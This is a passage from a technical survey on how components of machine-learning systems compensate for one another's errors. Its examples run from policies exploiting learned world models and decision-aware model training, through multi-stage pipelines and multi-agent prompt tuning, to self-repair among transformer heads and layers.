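|---|---|---|---|---|
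| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

The large drops in score on HumanoidBench come mainly from one task, in which a simulated robot reaches for a point. On that task, the penalty lowered TD-MPC2's score from 5,037 to 399 and BMPC's from 4,125 to 2,279. On the other seven tasks, TD-MPC2's average fell only from 150 to 133, and BMPC's rose from 289 to 370.

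The form of the penalty, which multiplies the average of the estimates by their spread, may explain the failure on the reaching task. Doubling every estimate quadruples the penalty but only doubles the predicted return, so a setting that suits tasks with small returns can be far too cautious for tasks with large returns.

On a task with a simulated running dog, episodes with more disagreement tended to have lower returns (rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93). Disagreement was less closely related to the error in the estimated return (correlations between 0.46 and 0.68). Penalizing disagreement will therefore also discourage some actions whose returns the planner has estimated well.

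### Repairing the model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that cautious methods keep policies away from parts of the environment where they might do well. They propose instead to correct the model with human judgements, by asking a person to choose the more realistic of two predicted transitions. People can see that a player in a maze should not pass through a wall, even if they could not write down the maze's physics.

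The question people are asked has to be about realism. In one illustration, a route through a maze takes three steps because it cuts through a wall, while a legitimate route takes seven. Someone asked which route is better might choose the shorter one, which would reward the exploit.

Training then raises the model's probability for the transition the human chose, relative to the other. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.3 to being blocked, the method gives the wrong transition a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, of being chosen. When the human chooses being blocked, the loss is large, and gradient descent changes the model to reduce it.

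Comparisons carry little information, so learning a model this way from scratch is expensive. About a million comparisons were needed to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the cost by starting from a trained model and asking mostly about states in which an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons, these were the percentages of transitions in a maze that the model predicted correctly:

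| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

For the two largest mazes, the confidence intervals for random questions and RENEW overlapped. The advantage of choosing questions was clearer on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After 100,000 comparisons, random questions had raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW had lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggested that random questions can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

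In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions made every comparison without mistakes, so the results do not show how well the method would work with human judgements. The main experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not the real return of a policy trained in it. A model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly could still let a policy pass through a wall, and one such error may be enough to create a false shortcut.

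### A small gap on one task

Spieler and Behnke also looked for exploitation directly, by comparing predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the policy must swing up a two-part pendulum. They used a version of Dream-MPC that had no penalty for uncertainty and was based on Dreamer, an existing method that trains a policy inside a learned model. They tested three training runs for ten episodes each, described the differences as "quite small", and concluded that the policy might not be exploiting the model.

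They suggested two reasons: the plans were short, and replanning after every action let the method correct for earlier prediction errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's policy also received a new observation at each step of the real game, but it had already learned its behaviour from the model's false predictions.

The difference in training schedule may matter as much. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model once, on random play. Dream-MPC with Dreamer alternates between training the model and collecting new data in the real environment with its current policy. If the policy starts to rely on a false prediction, the next batch of data will probably include cases where the prediction fails, and training can correct it. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended a similar cycle for harder tasks. Some later methods train the model and the policy on a joint objective.

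The Acrobot result shows that exploitation is not inevitable in practice, which is compatible with the theorems, but it covers only one task with a single control input. On the running-dog task, with 38 control inputs, TD-MPC2 overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later. A small gap also gives no information about policies that training rejected. When Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 on the running-dog task without planning, its return estimates for a much stronger policy were far too low and nearly the same for all episodes. Such errors can persist because a policy that avoids underrated actions never collects the data that would correct the estimates.

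## Policies and models that compensate for each other's errors

A policy can adapt to a model's errors, rather than exploit them, so that the two perform well together in the real environment. Making the model more accurate can then worsen their performance.

Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 100 km/h and needs 50 metres to stop. Its model overestimates braking distances by 20%, so it predicts 60 metres. The controller has learned from real stops to divide the predicted distance by 1.2, so it starts braking 50 metres before the line and the car stops at the line.

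An engineer then makes the model accurate and leaves the controller unchanged. The model now predicts 50 metres, and the controller starts braking at 41.7 metres. The car overshoots by 8.3 metres and, if it slows at a constant rate, crosses the line at about 41 km/h. A new controller that used the old model's predictions without correcting them would stop the car 10 metres short. The old model and the original controller form a chain like the one with factors u and v, where u = 1.2 and v = 1/1.2.

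### Prediction accuracy and reward

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately in the hope that the reward will improve too. They tested how well prediction accuracy and reward agree on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run.

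The researchers collected 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah. A planner used each model to control the system, and they averaged the reward over ten trials. They also computed each model's log likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to what happened next. They computed it on three kinds of data: recordings of expert performance, recordings made while learning the task, and samples from the whole range of states and actions.

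Models with a higher likelihood on the expert data tended to earn more reward, though with wide scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, with no clear trend on samples from the whole range. This is partly because the models had trained mostly on states that occur while solving the task. They predicted other states badly, but the planner rarely needed those predictions.

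Lambert and colleagues also altered one cart model to lower the reward from planning with it while keeping its likelihood high. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the actions planned with the original and altered models were similar except at one moment. A high likelihood therefore does not guarantee a high reward, although this experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

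The planner in these experiments searched for the actions with the highest predicted reward and had no trained parameters, so it could not have adapted to a model's errors. The results show that a model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of reward, but they do not show that models and policies compensated for each other's errors.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert trajectory. This helped with small data sets, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Training only on examples very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model had not learned what happens after small departures from it.

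### One objective for both components

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, proposed training the model and the policy on a single objective. The objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return, so a policy that scores high on it is guaranteed a high return in the real environment.

The idea is easiest to see with one step. Let p(s) be the real probability of outcome s, q(s) the model's probability, and r(s) the reward, which must be positive. The real expected reward is the average of r(s) · p(s)/q(s) over outcomes drawn from the model, because q cancels. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

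log(real expected reward) ≥ average over the model of [log r(s) + log(p(s)/q(s))]

The second term corrects for the model's errors. It is negative for outcomes that the model makes too likely and positive for outcomes that it makes too unlikely. For longer episodes with discount factor γ, the objective adds up discounted rewards of the form

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

where p and q are now the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. The bound holds for any model and any policy.

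Nobody knows p, so a third network, a classifier, estimates the correction. It receives transitions from the real environment and from the model, and learns to tell them apart. If C is the probability that it gives to a transition being real, then a perfect classifier has C/(1 − C) = p/q. Training alternates between the components:

- The policy learns to earn reward in the model while avoiding transitions that the classifier recognises as false.
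- The model learns to produce transitions that pass as real and lead to states of high value.
- The classifier keeps learning to separate the model's current transitions from real ones.

An imperfect classifier can make the objective exceed the real return, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

### The best model is optimistic

The model that maximises this bound need not be accurate. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 3 or 1 with equal probability. The real average is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. Here are three possible models:

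| Model's probability of the reward of 3 | Average reward it predicts | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.62 |

The best of these models predicts an average that is 25% too high. The objective includes a correction that exactly offsets this overestimate, since log 3 + log(0.5/0.75) and log 1 + log(0.5/0.25) both equal log 2.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that, in general, the best model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its real probability times its return. They proved this for a more complicated version of the bound, for which they had no training algorithm. If each action has only one possible outcome, the best model is accurate, because giving any probability to an impossible outcome would incur an infinite penalty.

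They first tested the method on small grids in which a player must reach a goal. In one grid, the player's chosen move was often replaced by a random one, and the optimistic model shifted these random moves towards the goal. A policy trained with this model solved the real task faster than one trained with the true dynamics, probably because it found the reward sooner. For this experiment, they calculated the optimistic model from the true dynamics instead of learning it.

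On another grid, the model had to treat each block of 3 × 3 squares alike, so it could not represent obstacles correctly. With the correction, the policy learned to avoid the model's errors, kept away from the obstacles and reached the goal. Without it, the policy tried to go through a wall. Avoiding the model's errors protects the return without requiring a second error to cancel the first.

For simulated robots, the correction meant to offset the model's optimistic bias hurt performance, apparently because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed it from the policy's reward but still trained the model with the new objective, so the policy and model no longer shared one objective.

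This practical version still roughly matched MBPO, a leading method that trains its model for accuracy, on three locomotion tasks. It beat MBPO on all four tasks with a robotic hand, and beat a method without a model on two of them. Some of its predictions were physically impossible. In one task, it predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

These results are weak evidence that inaccurate models help. Eysenbach and colleagues thought the method did better on the robotic hand because its model was more accurate. On a drawer-opening task, three of five training runs produced a model with much lower prediction error than the one trained for accuracy. The other two runs seem not to have converged. The method's return estimates on that task were more accurate and stable than MBPO's, so the policy did not appear to exploit the model's optimistic predictions.

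### Other decision-aware methods

Researchers call a model decision-aware if its training takes account of the decisions it will support. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and found four families:

- *Distribution correction* gives more weight to the data or predictions most relevant to the current policy. For example, it can emphasise transitions similar to those that the policy now produces.
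- *Control as inference* derives the objectives for the model and the policy from one probabilistic problem, as Eysenbach and colleagues did.
- *Value equivalence* trains the model to predict the value of future states correctly, and lets it get other features of those states wrong.
- *Differentiable planning* treats the model and the planner as one program and adjusts the model by gradient descent to improve the final result, such as the real return.

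Differentiable planning allows errors to cancel most freely, because its loss need not include a term for the model's accuracy. Different models can lead to the same best policy, so good decisions do not determine which model is learned. Wei and colleagues warned that correcting such a model in only some states may disrupt the cancellation that made it useful, as happened with the car.

The case for decision-aware training is strongest when a model cannot represent everything. In several studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed, its advantage appeared when researchers made the model smaller or added irrelevant variables. One value-based method behaved much like ordinary accuracy training when the network was large enough. This suggests that such methods can help by using a small model's capacity for what matters to decisions. Another method, however, handled irrelevant variables better on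 a simple control problem but not on simulated robots.

### Omitted detail or hidden errors

An inaccurate model that supports good decisions has two possible explanations. It may leave out details that make no difference, such as the colour of passing cars, or it may contain errors that only its own policy tolerates, such as the overstated braking distance. The return of the original pair is the same either way, but changing one component can separate them:

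| Change | If the model omits irrelevant detail | If the policy offsets the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model accurate, keep the policy | Return stays the same | Return falls |
| Keep the model and reward, find a new policy | New policy does well | New policy may do badly |
| Keep the model, change the reward | Works if the detail is still irrelevant | May do badly |

The test in the top row applies only to policies that use the model while acting. If a policy was trained inside a model but acts without it, replacing the model after training does not change the policy's behavior.

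Changing the reward is the least conclusive test of whether a policy and a model compensate for each other's errors. A model that omits the colour of other cars works for avoiding collisions but not for finding a taxi, even though it contains no error that a policy was offsetting. A model that fails with a new reward is therefore hard to reuse, but the policy may not have been compensating for its errors.

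### A new policy for the same model

MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games, suits the test with a new policy because it trains its model jointly with its policy and value estimates. The model predicts rewards, values and the policy's choices instead of future observations. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used each model to predict the total reward that other policies would earn over a number of steps, then compared the predictions with the real totals.

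The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies reliably, and their errors grew as the policies departed from the one that had collected the data. This limited how far planning could improve on the existing policy. In normal use, MuZero's search favours actions to which its policy network already assigns high probability, and the model is also more accurate for those actions. Like the policy on the grid with obstacles, the policy network keeps the search away from the model's worst errors but does not cancel them.

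This pattern alone does not show that joint training was responsible, because a model trained only for accuracy also predicts badly in states that its data do not cover, as Lambert and colleagues found on the cart. To isolate the effect of joint training, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, one jointly and one only for accuracy, and test both with the same new policies.

As a policy learns, it changes into one that is new to its model, even if nobody deliberately swaps in a different policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares a model that stays fixed with one that keeps learning from the policy's experience. The two models start out identical, and both are used to help compare possible actions. Late in training, on the comparisons with the largest predicted differences between actions, the agreement rate was 53–64% for the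 fixed model and 88–93% for the updated one. These figures come from a single random seed.

Continued training does not always help, because the policy also determines which data the model receives. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested agents in a maze where lava at first ended the episode with a penalty and later became safe, opening a shortcut. Dreamer never found the shortcut, probably because the model still predicted harm and the policy kept avoiding the lava, so each component's error preserved the other's. When Balloch instead made safe lava harmful, Dreamer adapted fully, presumably because it soon encountered the change on its usual route.

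### A new reward for the same model

Engineers can reuse a learned model for a new task only if it has learned what that task requires. Reuse is a common argument for learning a model, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes changing the goals or rewards without relearning the environment's dynamics. When Lambert and colleagues kept their cart models but moved the target position, control remained good near the original target and deteriorated further away, where the training data were sparse. These models were trained for accuracy, so gaps in the data can prevent reuse even without joint training.

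Eysenbach and colleagues moved the goal on their grid and trained new policies with the optimistic model from the original task. For two of the three new goals, the results were about the same as with the true dynamics. For the third, which also required going around the wall, only the optimistic model led to a solution, because its bias towards the old goal happened to help with the new one. A harder goal in the opposite direction would be a more demanding test.

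Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured what a model retains when it trains for one reward. The task depended on four variables, shown in images alongside a much more prominent distraction. When the model trained on a single value that depended on those variables, its internal state accounted for only 10% of their variation, compared with 76.5% when it had to predict all four. Training on one, two, three or four independent values made that many variables recoverable.

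A policy for a new reward could not use variables missing from that state. This limitation comes from omitting detail, not from any compensating error. It is also avoidable. Vakalis found that one reward was enough when learning to reconstruct the images had already captured the variables.

A planner must also be able to calculate the new reward from the model's predictions. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares planning with a model to imitating an expert across many tasks, and attributes the planner's theoretical advantage to its ability to calculate any task's reward while planning. A model like MuZero's predicts only the reward it was trained on, so it would need new training to predict a different one.

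Training on many tasks should leave less room for errors that suit only one policy. Wei and colleagues explain that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the number of policies and values to predict grows, until only the true model remains. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a related result for agents trained to reach many goals. It uses an agent's choices to reconstruct a model of a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The reconstruction became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

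Results with larger systems are less clear. Wei and colleagues describe a planner whose model transferred well to new tasks, even though training on many tasks had not made it more accurate. They also report that pre-training TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks almost doubled its performance on new tasks after further training, compared with starting from scratch. Nobody measured that model's accuracy, and the further training could have adapted the model and the policy to each other again.

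## Pipelines in which repairing one component makes the whole worse

In a pipeline, each component's output is the next one's input, and engineers often train the components one after another, with no gradient passing between them. A later component can still learn to correct an earlier one's usual mistakes if it trains on that component's actual output. In the chain, v does this when it trains with u frozen at 2, and correcting u afterwards makes the output worse.

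Retraining v on the corrected u cures this. In other pipelines, the output stays worse even after engineers retrain every later component.

### Correcting a captioning system by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to test repairs before anyone builds them. Crowdworkers corrected one component's output by hand, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and crowdworkers rated the result. The system wrote captions for photographs in three steps:

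1. A visual detector listed words for what the photograph showed, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model, with no access to the photograph, produced the 500 likeliest captions from those words.
3. A reranker chose the caption that best matched the photograph.

Each component had trained individually on the same collection of captioned photographs. These are the shares of satisfactory captions for 1,000 photographs:

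| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Each repair helped on average. Their separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from making all three together. If the components had mostly been cancelling one another's errors, single repairs would have made the system worse and only the full set would have helped.

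Some individual repairs did make the caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed the word "computer". Correcting the word list produced a caption that mentioned a person instead, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

Correcting only the activities in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, to 57.1%. The language model could not always turn a correct activity into a sensible sentence, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, a little more than correcting both. The slight drop and the small advantage over correcting both amount to about ten photographs in 1,000, so they may be due to chance.

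Nushi and colleagues suggested that a repair can cause new failures when engineers have tuned later components to suppress an earlier one's errors. They did not measure such tuning, and the teddy-bear caption could have arisen without it, because a language model that had never received the detector's mistakes could also favour people over teddy bears in sentences about glasses. They also left the later components unchanged, so the experiment does not show which failures retraining would have fixed.

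### Improvements that fail even after retraining

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call an improvement to one model self-defeating if at least one model that depends on its output ends up with a higher test loss after all the dependent models are retrained with the same methods as before. An improvement here means a replacement with a lower test loss on its own task. Correcting u in the chain is not self-defeating by this definition, because v relearns its part during retraining.

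They attributed the problem to entanglement between models, which Sculley and colleagues had summarised in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything".

To explain how harm can survive retraining, Wu and colleagues split the later model's avoidable error into three parts. Suppose these are the error rates for a classifier that works from an earlier model's output:

| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
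| Best possible, using the original input | 2% |
| Best possible, using the earlier model's output | 5% |
| Best of the type in use, such as linear classifiers | 9% |
| The one that training actually produces | 12% |

The avoidable error is then

12 − 2 = (5 − 2) + (9 − 5) + (12 − 9)

- The upstream error, here 3 points, is what the earlier model costs even the best possible classifier.
- The downstream approximation error, here 4 points, comes from restricting the classifier to one type.
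- The downstream estimation error, here 3 points, comes from limited data and imperfect training.

A better earlier model can increase any of these.

Upstream error rises when improving the earlier model removes information the later model needs. Suppose the earlier model turns photographs into features that separate cats from dogs. An improved version might separate them better by giving all dogs nearly the same features, but a later model that identifies dog breeds can then only guess, however long it trains.

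Approximation error can rise even when the earlier model passes on more information. Suppose the true values are −1, 0 and 1, and the later model must separate 0 from the other two using a single threshold. If the earlier model loses the sign, it outputs 1, 0 and 1. This error puts both nonzero values on the same side of 0, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every case correctly. If the earlier model is repaired to output −1, 0 and 1, no single threshold can separate 0 from both −1 and 1, and the later model gets at least one of the three values wrong even after retraining.

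Improving an earlier model raises the later model's estimation error when the improved output requires a later model that is harder to learn. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can fit curved boundaries but has only six training examples. After the earlier model improves, the best boundary is more complex, and six examples are too few to find it.

More training data can reduce estimation error, and a more flexible later model can reduce approximation error, but neither can restore information that the earlier model has removed.

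### Two earlier models with opposite errors

If the later model depends on two earlier models, u and v, the best version of one may depend on the errors of the other. The upstream compatibility error is the part of the upstream error that would disappear if v were replaced by the model that works best with u. Improving u can raise this error, because the old v may work poorly with the new u.

Suppose model u measures a wall from its left end to a door, model v measures from the door to the right end, and a later model w adds the two lengths. The true lengths are 4 and 6 metres. A shadow makes u and v both place the door half a metre too far to the right, so they output 4.5 and 5.5. The errors cancel, so the total of 10 metres is correct.

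If an engineer now repairs u, the outputs become 4 and 5.5, and the total is half a metre short. If the door were always misplaced by the same distance, retraining w would make it add half a metre. But if the distance and direction vary unpredictably between photographs, the error cannot be calculated from the outputs 4 and 5.5, and retraining w cannot restore the exact total. Repairing v as well would restore it.

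Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with classifiers. Two earlier models make anti-correlated errors, meaning that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, and a later model combines their outputs into perfect predictions. When one of the earlier models improves until it makes no errors, the later model gets worse. As described, this example requires the earlier and later models to have different targets, since otherwise the later model could copy the perfect one. In a second example, the improved model makes the same predictions as the other earlier model, so the later model loses the information that the less accurate version had added.

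Both illustrations are drawings and do not show measured data. Wu and colleagues suggest that such errors could arise in practice when the targets are related, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement and whether they will then buy the product.

### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Self-defeating improvements have been measured in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of photographs taken side by side. A first model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two photographs. A fixed formula converts disparity to depth, and separate detectors for cars and pedestrians use the resulting three-dimensional points.

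Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400, disparities of 40 and 10 pixels correspond to depths of 10 and 40 metres. Underestimating each disparity by one pixel increases the depth by about 0.3 metres for the near point and 4.4 metres for the far one. Training to minimise depth error therefore puts more emphasis on distant points than training to minimise disparity error.

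The original model trained on depth error and the improved one on disparity error. By the chosen test, average disparity error, the improvement lowered the loss from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then trained two kinds of detector on each model's output. These are their average precision scores for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better:

| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model |
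|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

When they scored the boxes as seen from above, all four detectors did worse with the improved model.

For cars, they inferred that the upstream error had increased. The improved model was better at estimating disparity on average and more accurate within 20 metres, but it was less accurate beyond that distance, where most of the cars were.

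The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where disparity estimates had improved. Ordinary retraining had not removed the harm, but the detector's training data had also included more distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparity model gave better results than the original, scoring 34.20 against 30.53 with Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 with Frustum PointNet.

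For Point-RCNN, though, this only brought the score back to about 34.42, which the original disparity model had achieved with a detector trained on pedestrians at all distances.

The large drop in pedestrian detection, at least, is good evidence that improving one component can harm the whole system even after the system is retrained. Neither explanation involves one component's error offsetting another's, so the experiment is not evidence of error compensation.

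### Tuning language-model calls separately

Many recent systems combine several language model calls, each acting as an agent whose prompt describes its role, such as planning or checking. The underlying models usually stay fixed, so engineers adapt the system by rewriting prompts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, describe a failure in which an agent follows its own instructions perfectly but misleads the agents after it. They compared two ways of choosing prompts automatically. One judges each agent's output in isolation, while the other also judges the next agents' outputs and the final answer. These are some of the scores, in percentages:

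| Team and test | Original prompts | Tuned in isolation | Tuned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, AQuA (mathematics) | 83.47 | 81.10 | 85.56 |
| Hierarchical, MBPP (programming) | 63.93 | 61.83 | 65.34 |
| Sequential, average of six tests | 65.31 | 66.56 | 70.39 |
| Hierarchical, average of six tests | 68.32 | 69.01 | 71.05 |

Isolated tuning thus lowered some scores but raised both averages. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*. For a team built on Qwen3.5-27B, the same isolated method lowered the score on a mathematics test from 75.78 to 73.05 and the average over five tests from 66.80 to 66.33. It raised the average with each of the four other models they tried.

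In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) reported larger changes. A prompt optimiser improved single agents on all five tasks they compared, but it changed the scores of teams by between −16.0 and +24.0 percentage points. It tuned the agents in a team one at a time but used the whole team's results as feedback, so the experiment did not test improving each agent by its own standard.

A lower team score after tuning also doesn't show that any agent had become better at its role, because the new prompt may have worked badly on new questions.

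### A router that resisted correction

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, made the stronger claim that later modules adapt to earlier modules' errors and that correcting those errors therefore does harm. Their system answered simulated requests from shop customers. One module rewrote each request, a planner interpreted it, a router chose a software tool, and a final module wrote the reply.

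A separate language model rated the severity of each module's failure from 0 to just under 1. The failure index is the sum of −log(1 − severity) over the modules. To find the main source of failure, Yoon and Kim replaced each module's output in turn with that of a stronger model. Replacing the router's output reduced the index most, by 1.018 on average, compared with 0.357 for the rewriter.

They then tried to repair one module at a time by adding five examples of mistakes and their corrections to its prompt. These are the changes in the failure index on 111 new requests:

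| Underlying model | Router corrected | Rewriter corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

This kind of repair therefore worked less well on the router, the module responsible for the most failure, than on the rewriter. But the results do not show that later modules had adapted to the router's errors. Replacing the router's tool choice with the correct one lowered the index by 2.007 with GPT-4o mini and 1.795 with Llama 4 Scout, whereas it should have done harm if the reply writer had depended on those errors.

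A simpler explanation is that the five examples made the router worse. Yoon and Kim found that the examples changed the router's choice of tool on about 10% of requests, but this does not show that the new choices were better. The harm was greatest for Qwen3-32B, which was given corrections of GPT-4o mini's mistakes rather than its own.

Their measure of co-adaptation is also open to doubt. It is the share of requests for which rerunning the router on corrected input gave a better result than keeping its old output. The share was 98.2% for GPT-4o mini, 96.0% for Qwen3-32B and zero for Llama 4 Scout, and the harm occurred in the two systems with high shares. But any router that makes good use of better input would score highly, even if it had not adapted to errors. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the link between the measure and the harm is only a correlation, and it rests on three systems.

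### Repairs that suit a different successor

The value of a repair can depend on what follows it even without such adaptation. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied agents that had failed at tasks requiring many steps. A repair replaced one action in the failed attempt, after which a model carried out the remaining steps. For a model e, they defined the repair's net gain as

R = p(success after the new action) − p(success after the original action)

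where e completes the task in both cases.

Researchers chose repairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using trial runs by either that model or its 14-billion-parameter relative. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the smaller model's net gain was 0.25 lower with repairs chosen from the larger model's runs than with those chosen from its own. In one failed attempt, going to the fridge was the smaller model's best repair at the first step, but it gained the larger model nothing there because that model would have succeeded anyway.

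Further training made the mismatch worse. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the smaller model on verified repairs, then used the resulting models to choose repairs for the original. The loss in net gain was 0.55 to 0.60. The fine-tuned models showed little preference between repairs whose effects on the original differed greatly. These losses are relative to a different choice of repair, so they do not show that the chosen repairs were worse than no repair.

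*The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that when language models read search results, irrelevant passages from stronger search systems mislead them more than those from weaker ones. A stronger system should also find more of the relevant passages, so this doesn't show that upgrading the search system lowers overall accuracy.

### When better components do make a better system

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* that a system's overall performance often does rise with the performance of each module. They used this pattern to choose a language model for each module, which raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model for all modules.

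In the clearest example, one module finds an arithmetic problem in a table and another solves it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but made mistakes in solving it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made mistakes in finding the problem but always solved it correctly. Using Claude to find the problem and Gemini to solve it produced perfect accuracy. Because the second module receives either the right problem or the wrong one, its errors have little chance of offsetting the first module's.

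Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that a better model in one module never makes another module worse, which they acknowledge isn't always true. *Optimas* (2025) instead learns a separate reward for each component, meant to track the whole system's performance. Engineers can then use that reward to improve a component for the system's benefit without running the rest of the system each time.

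## Language model components measured alone and in place

Nushi and colleagues judged each component of a captioning system by correcting its output and observing how the final caption changed. Researchers can test a component of a language model in a similar way, by removing it and running the rest of the model. They can also calculate what the component adds to the output by itself. The two measurements often disagree because later components behave differently when an earlier one is missing.

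### Two measurements of one component

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the current token. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it in two steps. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and then its MLP layer, a small network of hidden units or neurons, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logits determine the probabilities of those tokens.

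Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum of the components' contributions, as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed. A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the score. Its total effect is how far the score falls when researchers ablate it and let everything after it recompute.

Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the score of the word "Paris", and a later layer subtracts three quarters of whatever the head added. The head's direct effect is 4, but removing it also stops the subtraction of 3, so the score falls by only 1. Researchers call the difference of 3 self-repair.

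A different mechanism gives the same two measurements. The later component could be a backup head that adds nothing while the main head works and adds 3 when it is missing:

| Later component | Score with the head | Score without it | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases part of the head's output | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Acts as a backup | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 | 1 |

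### Removing whole layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found signs of both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and tracked the score of the model's top-ranked token. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 alternative prompts. They then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer.

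McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than expected from its direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input they may have needed. In the examples they show, removing one attention layer substantially increased the contribution of a single later attention layer and left the others almost unchanged. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

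Some late MLP layers did the opposite of the attention layers and lowered the score of the most likely token in the intact model. They lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was missing. McGrath and colleagues called this behaviour erasure.

After ablations in the middle of the network, where these responses were strongest, the growth in attention and the reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all of the response came from the erasing MLP layers, and the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

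### Removing single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

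Across several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. On average, the repair was incomplete and removing a head still lowered the score. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes removing a head raised the score. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of how much the score would fall if the head were removed.

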